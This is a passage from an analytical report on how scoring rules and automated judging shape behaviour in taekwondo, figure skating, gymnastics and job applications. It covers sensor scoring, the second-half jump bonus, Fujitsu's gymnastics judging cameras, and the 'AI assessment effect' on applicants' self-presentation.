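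Making turning kicks worth more does not bring back power either. Judges add the bonus only if the sensor has registered the kick, and a turning kick needs no more force to register than a plain one. An athlete who wants the bonus therefore has reason to find the lightest and safest movement that judges will accept as a turn. The federation could in principle give more points for harder kicks, using a measurement it already has. Márquez and colleagues list instant monitoring of a hit's energy among the system's advantages. Scoring kicks by energy would require consistent sensor readings, and it would reward athletes for hurting each other.

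#### Penalties and shorter contests

The federation also tried to discourage the front-leg style. Rules adopted in late 2016 penalised athletes who lifted a leg to block, or held or waved it in the air for more than three seconds to obstruct an attack. Moenig feared that penalties, each of which gives the opponent a point, would start to decide matches. In the 112 bouts from 2019, they accounted for 346 points, about 14 per cent of the total. Kim Sei Hyeok, a former coach of the South Korean team, proposed removing the sensors from the soles of the socks so that pushing kicks would no longer score. Well-executed side kicks that land with the sole would also have stopped scoring.

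In 2022 World Taekwondo replaced the cumulative score with a best-of-three system. The score returns to zero after each round, so an athlete can no longer build a large lead and then avoid fighting for the rest of the match. An athlete who receives five penalties in a round loses that round. Almeida and colleagues state that the new system eliminated passive strategies. World Taekwondo evidently still saw a problem, because its June 2026 *Amendment Proposal* gives the opponent two points instead of one when an athlete falls, runs away or crosses the boundary in the last ten seconds of a round. USA Taekwondo's *April 2026 Rules Update* records that World Taekwondo's general assembly ratified this change in Tashkent on 10 April.

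Researchers have studied how these rules affect effort more than how they affect technique. Almeida and colleagues cite a comparison in which elite athletes had about 15 per cent more lactate in their blood after a bout under the 2017 rules than under the old ones. They also report that at the Tokyo Olympics athletes spent 1.5 seconds skipping for every second of attack, compared with 6 to 8 seconds in studies from before 2008. Athletes are working harder, but these measurements don't show whether they use a wider or narrower range of kicks.

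The review is inconsistent about technique. According to its introduction, the changes since 2012 led to a greater diversity of kicks, but according to its conclusion, they favoured the front leg at the expense of diversity. The review also reports that the share of women's Olympic bouts that opened with a 3–0 lead from a head kick rose from zero in 2008 to 21.1 per cent in 2012. This comparison needs particular care because, according to Cho and colleagues, a head kick was not yet worth three points in 2008, so no bout could have opened that way.

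#### Sensors in the gloves

The January 2026 rules extended the sensors to punches. Taekwondo Canada (2026) told its members that all the scoring systems now include punch sensors. When athletes wear the new gloves, a punch scores only if the system measures enough force and a judge confirms that the technique was correct. A bout needs only one corner judge when the gloves and both sets of kick sensors are in use.

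Almeida and colleagues describe the gloves as an attempt to revive punching, which they say had nearly disappeared under electronic scoring. Cho and colleagues left punches out of their study because there were so few. By 2019, however, Márquez and colleagues recorded 256 scoring punches and 827 scoring kicks, so punches made up nearly a quarter of all scoring techniques. Judges had awarded all the punches. If the gloves reject light punches that judges used to accept, punching could decline.

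The same rules reduced human review of kicks. Coaches can no longer request a video replay of an unscored head kick when the athletes are wearing electronic headgear. The centre referee can still request one after stopping to count over an athlete who appears hurt, and the federation notes that some areas of the headgear have no sensors. According to research cited by Almeida and colleagues, 44 per cent of coaches' appeals of all kinds at the 2024 Paris Olympics led to a change in the points.

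The double test for punches resembles what some critics wanted for kicks. Moenig had called it a valuable suggestion to require both a sensor reading and the approval of judges, who can tell a proper kick from a monkey kick. Under the 2026 rules, the sensor alone still decides whether an ordinary kick to the trunk scores.

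## Itemised points and motion-tracking cameras in skating and gymnastics, 2004 to 2026

World Taekwondo gives each of four kinds of kick its own point value. Figure skating and artistic gymnastics do the same for hundreds of jumps, spins, leaps and somersaults, using itemised codes that assign points to each element of a performance and add them up. Human judges applied these codes by eye for years before cameras measured angles, so the early record shows the effects of itemising without automation.

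Both sports changed their scoring after an Olympic judging scandal. Warner recalls in *Olympics should lead way in AI* that a French skating judge at Salt Lake City in 2002 admitted being pressured to favour a Russian pair, who ended up sharing the gold medal with their Canadian rivals. The International Skating Union (ISU) replaced its marks out of 6.0 with an itemised code in the 2004–05 season. Gymnastics judges already added up the difficulty of each routine, but at the 2004 Athens Olympics they miscalculated it for Yang Tae-young of South Korea on the parallel bars. Paul Hamm of the United States kept the all-around title, and three judges were suspended. In 2006 the international gymnastics federation (FIG, now called World Gymnastics) removed the ceiling of 10 from its scores.

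Itemising points had benefits. *Revisiting judging reliability in taekwondo freestyle Poomsae*, a study of judged taekwondo forms, describes gymnastics scores as much more reliable since the sport separated difficulty from execution and set detailed criteria for each element.

### How a skating score adds up

In singles skating, a technical panel of two specialists and a controller identifies each element and decides whether the skater fully rotated each jump. Every element has a base value, and other judges grade its execution from −5 to +5. Since 2018, each grade step has added or removed a tenth of the base value, so a jump with a base value of 6 and a grade of +3 earns 6 + 1.8 = 7.8 points. The judges also give component marks for qualities of the whole programme, such as composition and presentation.

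Some artistry also counts towards the grade of execution. A post in *2018-2019 Season*, a thread on the Golden Skate forum, lists six criteria for grading a jump under the 2018 rules. Three of them (height and length, take-off and landing, and effortlessness) are compulsory for a +4 or +5. The others are body position, the steps or creative entry before the jump, and whether the jump matches the music. A +5 requires only five criteria, so a skater who meets all the others can ignore the music and still get a +5.

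### The second-half bonus

Jumps are harder on tired legs, and the ISU used to multiply the base value of every jump in the second half of a singles programme by 1.1. A 2018 proposal by Canada's federation, reproduced in another post in *2018-2019 Season*, quoted the official purpose of the bonus as "even distribution of difficulties". But skaters lost nothing by leaving the first half without jumps, so the largest bonus went to programmes that put every jump in the second half, which is the opposite of an even distribution.

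Alina Zagitova of Russia won the 2018 Olympic title with every jump in the second half of both her programmes. To see what this order was worth, suppose a free skate has seven jumping passes, each a single jump or a combination, with base values of 11, 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3, for a total of 46 points.

| Order of the jumps | Bonus under the old rule | Bonus under the 2018 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest three in the first half, other four in the second | 1.8 | 1.2 |
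| All seven in the second half, hardest first | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Easiest four in the first half, hardest three last | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Under the old rule, moving every jump into the second half added 2.8 points to the first of these programmes. Zagitova won by 1.31 points, but the bonus may not have decided the title, because the runner-up also earned the bonus on her late jumps.

Zagitova's jumps were harder because they came late in the programme, so the bonus did reward difficulty. But its stated purpose was to encourage balance, and she raised her score by making the programme less balanced. By that standard, this was metric gaming. It did not depend on automated judging, because anyone could work out the highest-scoring order of jumps from the rule book.

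Hersh reported in *Balancing act* that the ISU's congress in Seville curtailed the practice that June. Canada had proposed a maximum of two bonus jumps in the short programme and four in the free skate, but the rule that took effect was stricter. According to Skate Canada's *Application of Credit for Jumps Executed After the Halfway Point* (2018), only the last jump of the short programme and the last three of the free skate earn the bonus, and only if they fall in the second half. In the invented programme, the highest-scoring order now puts four passes early, so the skater has no reason to leave the first half empty. However, the bonus gives the skater a reason to save the most difficult jumps for the end, when a fall is most likely.

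IFS Magazine's *New Season New Rules* called this the "Zagitova Rule" and reported that, at the same time, the ISU cut the base values of quadruple jumps and the triple Axel, reduced the men's free skate from eight jumping passes to seven, and let a skater repeat only one quadruple. The limit on repeats protects variety within a programme by stopping a skater from filling it with one high-scoring jump, but it does less for variety across the field, because every skater can still choose the same seven passes.

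Small differences in points can also influence which jumps skaters choose. Rocker Skating's *Opining on 57th ISU Congress* explains that a jump followed directly by an Axel counts as a sequence and earns 80 per cent of the combined base values, while an ordinary combination earns the full sum. With invented values of 4 for the first jump, 3 for a double Axel and 1 for a double toe loop, the sequence is worth 5.6 and the combination 5. The harder second jump adds only 0.6 points, and Rocker Skating expected pairs to choose the combination more often.

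### Spins, jumps and the evidence on programme content

A spin's base value depends on its level, which the technical panel sets by counting difficult features such as a demanding variation of position or a change of edge. Skaters therefore have a reason to hold a position that counts, such as pulling the free foot up behind the head, even if it doesn't suit their body or the music. Such positions spread under the new code, and critics complained that spins had begun to look alike. That would be a narrowing of style, but the studies of programme content can't confirm it because they counted jumps, not spin positions.

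*Figure skating*, a study of the men's and women's singles at the European and World Championships, used the number of revolutions in a jump because this does not depend on the judges' marks. Jumps with fewer rotations became rarer as harder jumps replaced them. This is good evidence that programmes changed, but the data begin with the new scoring code. *Jumping Performance Development in Junior Single Figure Skating at International Championships* states that the code altered competitive strategies by emphasising rotation, but it also covers only the years since 2005. Neither study can therefore compare skaters before and after the change, and skaters had already been adding rotations for decades under the old marks.

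A shift to harder jumps does not necessarily mean less variety either. A field that moves from doubles and triples to triples and quadruples may have the same effective number of jumps. Points are an even poorer guide, because the ISU keeps changing what it awards them for. *Performance Increases in Pair Skating and Ice Dance at International Championships* reports that the total scores of the best ice dancers fell after a 2010 rule change, which does not mean they had become worse dancers.

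### How the gymnastics cameras work

A gymnast's difficulty score is the total value of the hardest elements in the routine, plus credit for how they are combined. The execution score starts at 10. Judges take off a tenth of a point for a small error and a full point for a fall, and they also deduct for poor artistry. A human judge has to decide from one seat, in a fraction of a second, whether a split reached 180 degrees or a body stayed straight.

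The Judging Support System (JSS), which the Japanese company Fujitsu developed with FIG, measures such positions. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI is changing gymnastics judging* (2024), the project began in 2015, when Morinari Watanabe, soon to be FIG's president, joked to a Fujitsu manager that robots would be judging gymnastics before long, and the manager took it as an assignment. Early versions scanned the gymnast with lasers. IEEE Spectrum's *Fujitsu Plans to Support Professional Judges With Lidar and AI* gives a target error of less than a centimetre and quotes the developer's "final goal" of automating the judges' scores.

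The current system uses ordinary high-definition cameras, four for most apparatus and eight for the floor. According to OA Sport's *Tecnologia, intelligenza artificiale e JSS* (2026), software finds the gymnast's joints in the images, turns them into coordinates and joins these into a digital skeleton. It calculates measurements such as the arch of the trunk and the angles of the hips and knees, then compares the movement with the elements in the rule book. FIG explains that deep learning finds the joints, while fixed rules programmed from the rule book identify the elements.

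The JSS applies written definitions to measured angles, so a gymnast who meets a definition has done what the rule book asks. A neural network trained to mark whole routines might instead reward features nobody had chosen. The remaining opportunities for gaming the JSS are in the definitions themselves and in measurement errors.

Fujitsu told MIT Technology Review that the system recognises about 2,000 elements and agrees with a human's identification about 90 per cent of the time. If a score depends on eight elements and the disagreements are independent, the machine and the human will agree on all eight in only about 43 per cent of routines. The 90 per cent figure also doesn't show whether the machine or the human was wrong when they disagreed.

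### From inquiries to the difficulty panel

Fujitsu (2023) sets out how the coverage grew at successive world championships:

| Year | Apparatus added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Pommel horse, rings, men's vault, women's vault | 4 |
| 2021 | Balance beam | 5 |
| 2022 | High bar, uneven bars | 7 |
| 2023 | Parallel bars, men's floor, women's floor | 10 |

At Antwerp in 2023, the system was available on every apparatus but was used for few scores. The panel supervising the competition decided when to consult it, and did so only for inquiries, in which a gymnast challenges a difficulty score, and for blocked scores, in which a judge and a supervisor disagree significantly. Officials did not yet consider it ready for connections on the beam or dance elements on the floor. A gymnast preparing for Antwerp had little reason to train for the cameras, since the system would not be used to check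 most routines.

This changed at Rotterdam in October 2026. Officials on all ten apparatus had access to the analysis, which took 10 to 15 seconds, according to EssentiallySports. People still awarded every score. Johanna Gratt, an Austrian judge who has liaised between the federation and Fujitsu, said the system could settle difficult decisions but needed refinement and occasional human correction.

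According to EssentiallySports, Watanabe told The Athletic that he dreams of replacing the judges entirely and leaving the scoring to machines. He accepted that people would still have to write the rules and handle exceptional cases. He has moved slowly toward this position. In 2019, officials of the federation and Fujitsu told reporters that replacing judges was not the plan "for now", as NDTV recorded, and Rick Mc (2021), in *Watanabe*, quotes him as saying that the system might substitute for humans in the future.

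The next goal is the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. Watanabe told The Athletic that talks were advanced, and in late November 2026 Marks & Clerk's *AI-assisted Judging Potentially To Make Its Olympic Debut In 2028* (2026) still called them advanced. He had already tried and failed to get the system into the Tokyo and Paris Games. Kommersant's *По телам их узнаете их* attributes much of the difficulty to a commercial conflict with the watchmaker Omega, which has an exclusive contract for Olympic timing and scoring until 2032. Watanabe did not explain how he would resolve this conflict.

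His case for automation rests partly on past injustices, only some of which automated scoring might have prevented. A second calculation of difficulty might well have caught the error in Yang's score. But the dispute over the American gymnast Jordan Chiles at the Paris Olympics was about whether her coach had submitted an inquiry four seconds late, which no measurement of her routine could have settled.

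### Downgraded vaults in Rotterdam

Several gymnasts in Rotterdam lost points because officials classified a body position less generously than the gymnasts had expected. EssentiallySports' *10-Time World Team Gymnast Leaves Frustrated After Judging Takes Away Medal* (2026) reports that Ellie Black of Canada performed a vault with a full twist that she intended as a layout, with the body straight. Officials credited it as a pike, with the hips bent, which cost her 0.6 points in qualification and again in the final, where she finished fifth. If the whole deduction came off one of her two vaults in the final, it lowered her average by 0.3.

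Black had compared footage and thought her vaults in Rotterdam were better than those at the Paris Olympics, where judges had accepted the layout. She said that officials were now using Fujitsu's system to measure hip angle. She thought the judges in Rotterdam should have credited a layout and deducted points for form.

Two men had a similar complaint about another vault. Bermudez reports in *AI-Assisted Gymnastics Judging Could Be Coming to LA 2028 Olympics* that Carlos Yulo of the Philippines had the difficulty of his piked vault reduced from 5.6 to 5.2. "I'm not a robot," he objected. Harry Hepworth of Britain, who also lost four tenths, said the system had mistaken his bent legs for a tuck. He said he had bent them during the half twist to prepare for landing, which he thought was the most sensible way to avoid an injury.

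Both complaints concern a scoring threshold. A bend that loses the gymnast a tenth of a point as an execution error may lose four to six tenths if it changes which vault is credited. The gymnast therefore gains most from the last few degrees needed to reach the threshold and little from improving the position beyond it.

Thresholds can also apply to only part of a movement. Under FIG's *Newsletter* (2026), a double backward somersault dismount from the uneven bars counts as stretched only if the gymnast holds that position for "the majority" of the somersault between being horizontal, with her stomach facing the floor, and being upside down. A piked double somersault has a lower difficulty value, so gymnasts have a reason to time the straight phase for that part of the flight. The programmers of a camera system must turn "the majority" into a number.

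The cameras may not have caused the downgrades. Black also said that officials had changed how they judged layouts under the current code, so a strict human panel might have reached the same decisions. All three accounts come from gymnasts who lost points, and none shows that anyone has changed style. EssentiallySports suggests that Black might learn a different vault, known as a Rudi, but doesn't quote her committing to it. If she does switch, the 14.600 that a South Korean finalist earned with a Rudi may have influenced her as much as the camera did.

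### A judge that is too exact

Before any of this, Mazurova, Standaert and colleagues (2021), in *Paradoxical Tensions Related to AI-Powered Evaluation Systems in Competitive Sports*, had asked people in the sport what they expected. Between May 2019 and March 2021 they interviewed 20 international judges, 11 gymnasts, 8 coaches, 7 fans, 2 technical directors of national federations, and 2 representatives each from FIG and Fujitsu.

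Most of the 52 expected the machine to be more accurate than people, and many saw this as a problem. One judge gave the hypothetical example of a skill with a 45-degree limit, which would be rejected if a camera measured 44.9 degrees but which a human judge might accept. A gymnast said that judges accept a position close to a handstand, while a machine would measure 97 degrees and deduct a tenth. A coach said the programmers could allow a margin of error, but a generous one would undermine the reason for using a computer.

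The interviewees worry that exact measurement will lower scores. It would also change what is worth practising, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the typical error (standard deviation) in estimating an angle is 5 degrees for a human judge and 1 degree for a camera, and both credit an element whenever their estimate reaches the threshold.

| True position | Chance of credit from the human | Chance of credit from the camera |
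|---|---|---|
| 5° short | 16% | almost 0% |
| 1° short | 42% | 16% |
| 1° beyond | 58% | 84% |
| 5° beyond | 84% | almost 100% |
| 10° beyond | 98% | almost 100% |

A gymnast needs about 10 degrees to spare to be nearly certain of the credit from a human judge, but only 2 or 3 degrees with a camera. The camera's precision therefore removes a reason to do clearly better than the rule requires. The body protector in taekwondo has a similar effect on athletes' incentives. Gymnasts who wanted a high execution score or the crowd's approval would still have a reason to do more.

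The real system's errors may be systematic. EssentiallySports describes a test on leaps by nine female college gymnasts, in which the JSS measured the maximum split angle an average of 1.1 degrees higher than laboratory motion-capture equipment did. With an error of that size, a split of 179 degrees would read as just over 180 and earn full credit. Several of Mazurova and colleagues' interviewees feared that the error would vary with physique, which an average over nine women of similar standing cannot show. One judge noted that if the software put the joints in the wrong place for a certain type of body, it would repeat the mistake every time.

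### Artistry and the rewriting of the rules

The interviewees' other main doubt was whether a machine could judge artistry. Judges asked how a computer would assess a gymnast's face or the fit between a movement and the music. One, whom the study calls Lilly, predicted that "we will have every exercise look the same". Most interviewees in *Computerised gymnastics judging scoring system implementation* (Allen, Fenton and Parry, 2021) also thought that the system could not judge artistry. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence across Task Types*, which draws on 45 interviews, lists the same limitation, along with too much precision.

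These are forecasts, not findings, however often they are repeated. When Mazurova and colleagues conducted their interviews, the judges knew little about what the system could do, and many feared for their positions. An interview study can establish what people in the sport expect and why, but not that routines will converge.

Writing rules that a machine can apply could also make gymnasts' styles more uniform. Fujitsu had about 100 people working on the project, and two of them were helping FIG make the code compatible with the machine. They had to replace words such as "straight" with numbers, perhaps exactly 180 degrees or anything from 179 to 181. One interviewee said that Chinese gymnasts tend to prefer a very straight line and Western gymnasts an open, arching one, and that whoever won the argument could build a bias into the program. A single numerical definition may not leave room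 for both styles in the way that a panel of judges with mixed tastes does, and the people who chose the number would then have caused the narrowing.

Gymnasts adapted to the code long before it had numbers a machine could use. A judge called Bob compared it to a tax return, in which "you optimize for the regulations". He said that difficulty had become more important in men's gymnastics over time, at the expense of artistry. By his account, human judging also neglected qualities that were not measured. He said officials tried to fix such problems in the next version of the rules, but he worried that without experienced judges nobody would know which rules to fix.

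### Cameras in skating and snowboarding

Skating is at an earlier stage. In a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail in February 2026, the ISU said it had spent two years testing a system with six cameras around the rink. The system measures the rotation, height and distance of jumps, and the positions in spins. The ISU first wants to give the data to its technical panels and may later use them in scoring. It had set no date for using them in scoring and planned to review progress after the world championships that March.

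Skaters can already use similar measurements in practice. OOFSkate, an app by Jerry Lu and Jacob Blindenbach, uses a phone or tablet camera to analyse a jump's height, rotation speed, airtime and landing. An Associated Press report from December 2025, published by WTOP, describes a quadruple toe loop by the American skater Andrew Torgashev that looked perfect to the naked eye. The app showed he had landed a quarter turn short. Skaters can also compare a jump with their own earlier attempts and those of leading rivals.

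Lu and Blindenbach hope to eventually automate the technical calls in competition. Even if they never do, the app makes some qualities much easier to practise than others. A skater can see after every attempt whether a jump gained a few degrees of rotation, but has no comparable reading for musical interpretation. The extra rotation is a real improvement, not gaming, but skaters could neglect the rest of the programme if they spend less time on it to practise jumps. Nobody has published a study of how skaters with the app divide their time.

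Snowboarding tried automated scoring of whole runs in the SuperPipe competitions at the 2025 X Games, where an AI system scored runs from video while human judges decided the medals. In allAfrica's *AI is Coming to Olympic Judging*, Willem Standaert, one of the researchers in the gymnastics study, notes that the organisers have released no comparison between the two sets of scores. The trial therefore gives no evidence on accuracy, and riders had no reason to adapt to the AI system because its scores did not affect the results.

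Critics of the trial asked how an AI would score a trick it had never seen. Gymnastics partly avoids this problem because officials usually assign a value to a new element before a gymnast performs it in competition. Snowboarding has no catalogue of tricks with set values, and its judges and crowds value surprise. If an AI scored unfamiliar tricks too low, riders would have a reason to stick to known ones. Standaert also mentions earlier research in which the criteria used by human halfpipe judges gradually changed riders' style, which suggests that criteria can have this effect without automated judging.

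### Machines for technique, people for artistry

The ISU's director general, Colin Smith, proposes that cameras deal with the "cut-and-dry aspects" so that judges can concentrate "on the artistry, on the human element". The makers of OOFSkate want much the same, and Mazurova (2022), in *Hybrid Use of Automation and Augmentation in Introducing AI Applications*, saw potential in combining the two in gymnastics. The best reason for doing so comes from Paolo Pizzocari, a former international skating judge, who says that officials have to assess dozens of criteria within seconds and could watch the performance if a camera took over rotations and edges.

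This would protect the judging of artistry, but performers may still spend less time on it. Suppose credit for an element is worth half a point, and a month of practice can either move a position from 1 degree short of the threshold to 1 degree beyond it or raise the artistry marks by 0.2. Based on the table of angles, the technical practice raises the chance of credit from a human judge by 16 percentage points, worth 0.08 points on average, so artistry is the better use of the month. With the camera, it raises the chance by 68 percentage points, worth 0.34 points on average, so technique becomes the better use, even though the rules give artistry as much weight as before.

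The effect reverses for a gymnast already 5 degrees beyond the threshold. Another 5 degrees would still gain about 0.07 under the human judge but almost nothing under the camera, so a gymnast judged by camera is freer to work on artistry. Under a divided panel, performers close to a threshold would probably put more effort into technique, and those well beyond it would put in less. But ambitious athletes tend to keep adding harder elements, which puts them back near a threshold.

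The outcome also depends on how well judges use their freed attention. If they became better at telling a moving performance from a dull one, skaters could also count more on artistry to raise their marks. But federations increasingly score the judges. The ISU has analysed more than 750,000 marks for elements and almost 270,000 component marks to identify inconsistent judging, and Bob told Mazurova and colleagues that a judge whose scores vary too much will not go to the Olympics. A judge who wants to keep the job is safest giving the component mark that colleagues are likely to give. When marks cluster like this, a skater gains little by attempting something original.

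Skaters must already reach a minimum technical score to enter ISU championships, according to the ISU's *Figure Skating Judging System*. A strong interpreter whose jumps are too weak to reach that score cannot compete there, so the championship judges never mark the interpretation.

Even with a divided panel, performers still receive a single total, so they have a reason to trade artistry for technique. Separate medals would ease the problem, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis. A federation that wants to keep a single title could give artistry more weight when it introduces the cameras, and adjust the weight again after seeing how programmes change.

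### Whether the cameras have changed style

No published study has yet measured a change in style caused by the cameras in any of these sports. *A Focused Narrative Review of Selected Evidence on Gymnastics Training Optimization* finds that research on judging technology has mainly examined accuracy, consistency, objectivity and the recognition of elements. The complaints from Rotterdam, made only weeks ago, are the first sign that the measurements matter to gymnasts in competition.

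Gymnastics is nevertheless well suited to such a study because the JSS reached the rings in 2019, the beam in 2021, the high bar in 2022 and the parallel bars in 2023. Researchers could calculate the effective number of elements on each apparatus every season and see whether it changed when the cameras arrived, using the apparatus still without cameras as a comparison group. Changes to the code would complicate this, and the limited use of the system before Rotterdam would make any early effect small. The arrangement in Rotterdam might have a larger effect, but it covered all ten apparatus at once, leaving none for comparison.

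## Job applicants who believe an AI is assessing them, 2019 to 2026

People who apply for a job through an automated system usually know neither the criteria nor their score, so they behave in the way they imagine will score well. Gymnasts, by contrast, can look up what a vault is worth, and taekwondo athletes see the point on the scoreboard as soon as a kick scores.

Employers especially automate two stages of hiring, résumé screening and interviews. Screening software scores how well each résumé matches the job description. In an asynchronous interview, applicants record answers to set questions, and a recruiter or a program scores the recordings later. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, describe the AI scorer on an interview platform that more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used at the time. The scorer uses a transcript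 and ignores the applicant's face and voice. One model extracts features from the text. A second, trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts, marks each answer from 0 to 5 for communication and for one other quality, such as adaptability, composure or relationship-building.

Applicants guess at the criteria an AI uses to assess them. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of asynchronous AI interviews, 41 Reddit users and 9 interviewees described deliberately using certain keywords. One Reddit user thought that hitting the right phrases mattered more than honesty. Unlike candidates who memorise templates for language tests and can compare their scores afterwards, job applicants rarely get a score to learn from, so gaming the criteria they imagine can backfire. An applicant who describes careful analysis when asked about relationship-building may score lower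 than one who answers the question.

More applicants now know that AI is used to assess them, because Illinois (2019), New York City (2021) and the European Union (2024) passed laws on disclosing its use.

### The AI assessment effect

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 preregistered studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI, rather than a person, to assess them. They called this the AI assessment effect.

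In an exploratory survey, Equalture, a company that sells game-based hiring tests, asked 1,421 applicants two questions without telling them who or what would assess them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly tended to report adapting their behaviour more. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in reported adaptation.

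In a field pilot, Goergen and colleagues posted two advertisements for an event planner on Upwork, a website for freelancers. The advertisements differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess applications. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Across the 278 applicants, the average rating was 4.41 among those who expected an AI assessor and 4.02 among those who expected a human. The researchers alternated batches of invitations between the two advertisements, so assignment was not fully random. Freelancers then chose whether to apply, and more analytical people may have been more willing to apply to an AI. The question also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which gave them a reason to tailor their answers.

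Study 1 avoided self-selection by assigning participants at random. The researchers asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college. They told some that an AI would assess how they approached a task and others that a person would, without saying what the task was.

| Self-description on a 7-point scale | AI assessor | Human assessor | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical approach | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
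| Intuitive approach | 4.20 | 4.82 | −0.43 |

The last column, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If answers are normally distributed, a d of 0.44 means a random person from the AI group would be more analytical than a random person from the human group about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the assessor made no difference. In four further studies with 1,424 people, d ranged from 0.22 to 0.72.

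The effect also appeared in a sample chosen to match the American population by age, sex and ethnicity (d = 0.30 among the 1,166 people who completed both parts). Goergen and colleagues tested whether the effect varied with more than a dozen characteristics, including knowledge of AI, attitudes to it and how often people used it. Only age made a significant difference, with a stronger effect among younger people. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

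#### People who switched assessor

Study 3 followed the same people across two sessions at least four days apart. In the first session, participants described their approach to tasks for an AI assessor, a human assessor, or with no mention of assessment. Among those who returned for the second, analytical scores from the first averaged 5.85, 5.60 and 5.42 respectively. People made themselves sound more analytical for a human too, but by less than half as much as for an AI. Goergen and colleagues treat the unassessed answers as an approximation of the truth, although people can flatter themselves without an assessor.

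In the second session, the researchers again randomly assigned each of the 1,138 returning participants to an AI or a human. Those who switched rated themselves as more analytical for the AI, with an average of 6.00 compared with 5.52 for the human. The published figures imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, more than twice the average change. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, about a third of these people did not describe themselves as more analytical for the AI. Some of that variation arises because people often answer the same questions slightly differently the second time.

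Goergen and colleagues simulated an employer that accepts anyone who scores above 6, and calculated that 27 per cent of participants would pass only if an AI assessed them. Other thresholds gave similar patterns. The 27 per cent figure probably overstates the assessor's effect, because some people would cross a threshold between sessions even with the same assessor, and some would cross in the other direction.

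Many employers also rank applicants for a fixed number of places. If an AI assesses everyone and they all add half a point, the same people get the jobs. When employers rank applicants this way, the effect changes who they hire only if some applicants exaggerate more than others, as the variation in Study 3 suggests they might.

### Testing the belief behind it

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a common belief that AI values analysis above intuition. In Study 1, participants rated how much their assessor prioritised analytical qualities, averaging 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through this belief. Having an AI assessor raised the belief by 1.61 points, and each extra point was associated with a self-description 0.18 points more analytical. The product of these two figures is about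 0.3 points, most of the total difference of 0.41 in how analytical participants said they were.

This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers measured people's beliefs without changing them. Someone who values analysis might both describe themselves as analytical and assume the assessor values it too.

Later studies therefore tried to change the belief. They also replaced self-ratings with a task that mattered slightly more to participants. To win a place in a pool of research participants, they ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes. The score is the sum of the ranks given to the analytical attributes, from 10 if all four come first to 26 if all four come last. A score of 18 is an even balance.

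| Study | Participants | Median, AI | Median, human | Median, third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,789 | 16 | 18 | none |
| 5a | 2,321 | 18 | 20 | 20 (AI, after considering that their expectations might be wrong) |
| 5b | 2,370 | 19 | 20 | 21 (AI, after giving a reason it might focus on intuition) |
| 6 | 2,330 | 18 | 20 | 19 (AI at first, with a human making the final decision) |

In Study 5a, the third group wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and the effect disappeared. In Study 5b, some participants were told that it was a "misjudgment" to think an algorithm cannot process emotion and intuition, and were asked for a reason why it might focus on them. They presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human assessor did, which reversed the effect.

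The reversal is good evidence that applicants respond to what they think the assessor wants, but the change in belief may not explain all of it. In a pretest with other participants, the same exercise made beliefs about the AI nearly equal to beliefs about a human (5.05 and 5.01), which should have removed the effect without reversing it. Writing about intuition may itself have made people rank intuitive attributes higher, and nobody with a human assessor did a similar exercise. The writing task also led more people to drop out of Study 5b (144, compared with 31 and 34 in the other two groups), so those who remained may have been unusually cooperative.

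The differences in the ranking task were all small, at most two places in the sum of four ranks. Most participants were paid volunteers from Prolific, a website for online research, and had much less at stake than someone who needs a job. The belief may also weaken as people get used to AI systems that chat fluently about feelings. In the representative sample, the effect was not significantly weaker among frequent AI users, but that comparison cannot show how the same people will change over time.

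### Does the shift make applicants more alike?

The researchers made stronger claims when writing for managers than they did in the paper. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, as reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes candidates as presenting a "potentially more homogeneous version of themselves". The abstract of the Harvard Business Review version, by Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2026), omits "potentially" and lists "more uniform self-presentations" among the findings. A University of St.Gallen press statement, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), warned of a possible loss of diversity in thinking styles and personality.

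A higher average does not imply less variety. Suppose four applicants would rate themselves 2, 3, 4 and 5 for a human:

| Response to the AI assessor | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Everyone adds 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| The two most intuitive add 2 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| The two most analytical add 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

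The average rises by one point in each of the last three rows, but the applicants become more alike in only one of them. The main text of the 2025 paper reports averages, medians and tests of the differences between them. It gives no standard deviations for the separate groups and no test of whether answers were less spread out under AI assessment. Goergen and colleagues have posted their data, so other researchers can compare the spread. They would have to allow for the scale's maximum of 7, because with an average of 6.00, answers would bunch near the top even if people's intentions varied as much as before.

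The ranking task provides weak and mixed evidence on whether styles narrow. In Study 4, the median moved from an even balance under the human to an analytical tilt under the AI. In Studies 5a and 6, it moved from an intuitive tilt to an even balance, which suggests that applicants split more equally between presenting themselves as analytical and as intuitive. If the share who lead with analysis rises from 40 to 50 per cent, the effective number of styles rises from 1.96 to 2, and it returns to 1.96 if the share reaches 60 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to predict that styles will narrow if nearly everyone comes to emphasise analysis, but the published results do not demonstrate this.

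The managers' article recommends that companies check whether candidates' answers are becoming more alike. The check would be more informative if a company also had answers from applicants who expected a human assessor.

### A trial with real applications in Ghana

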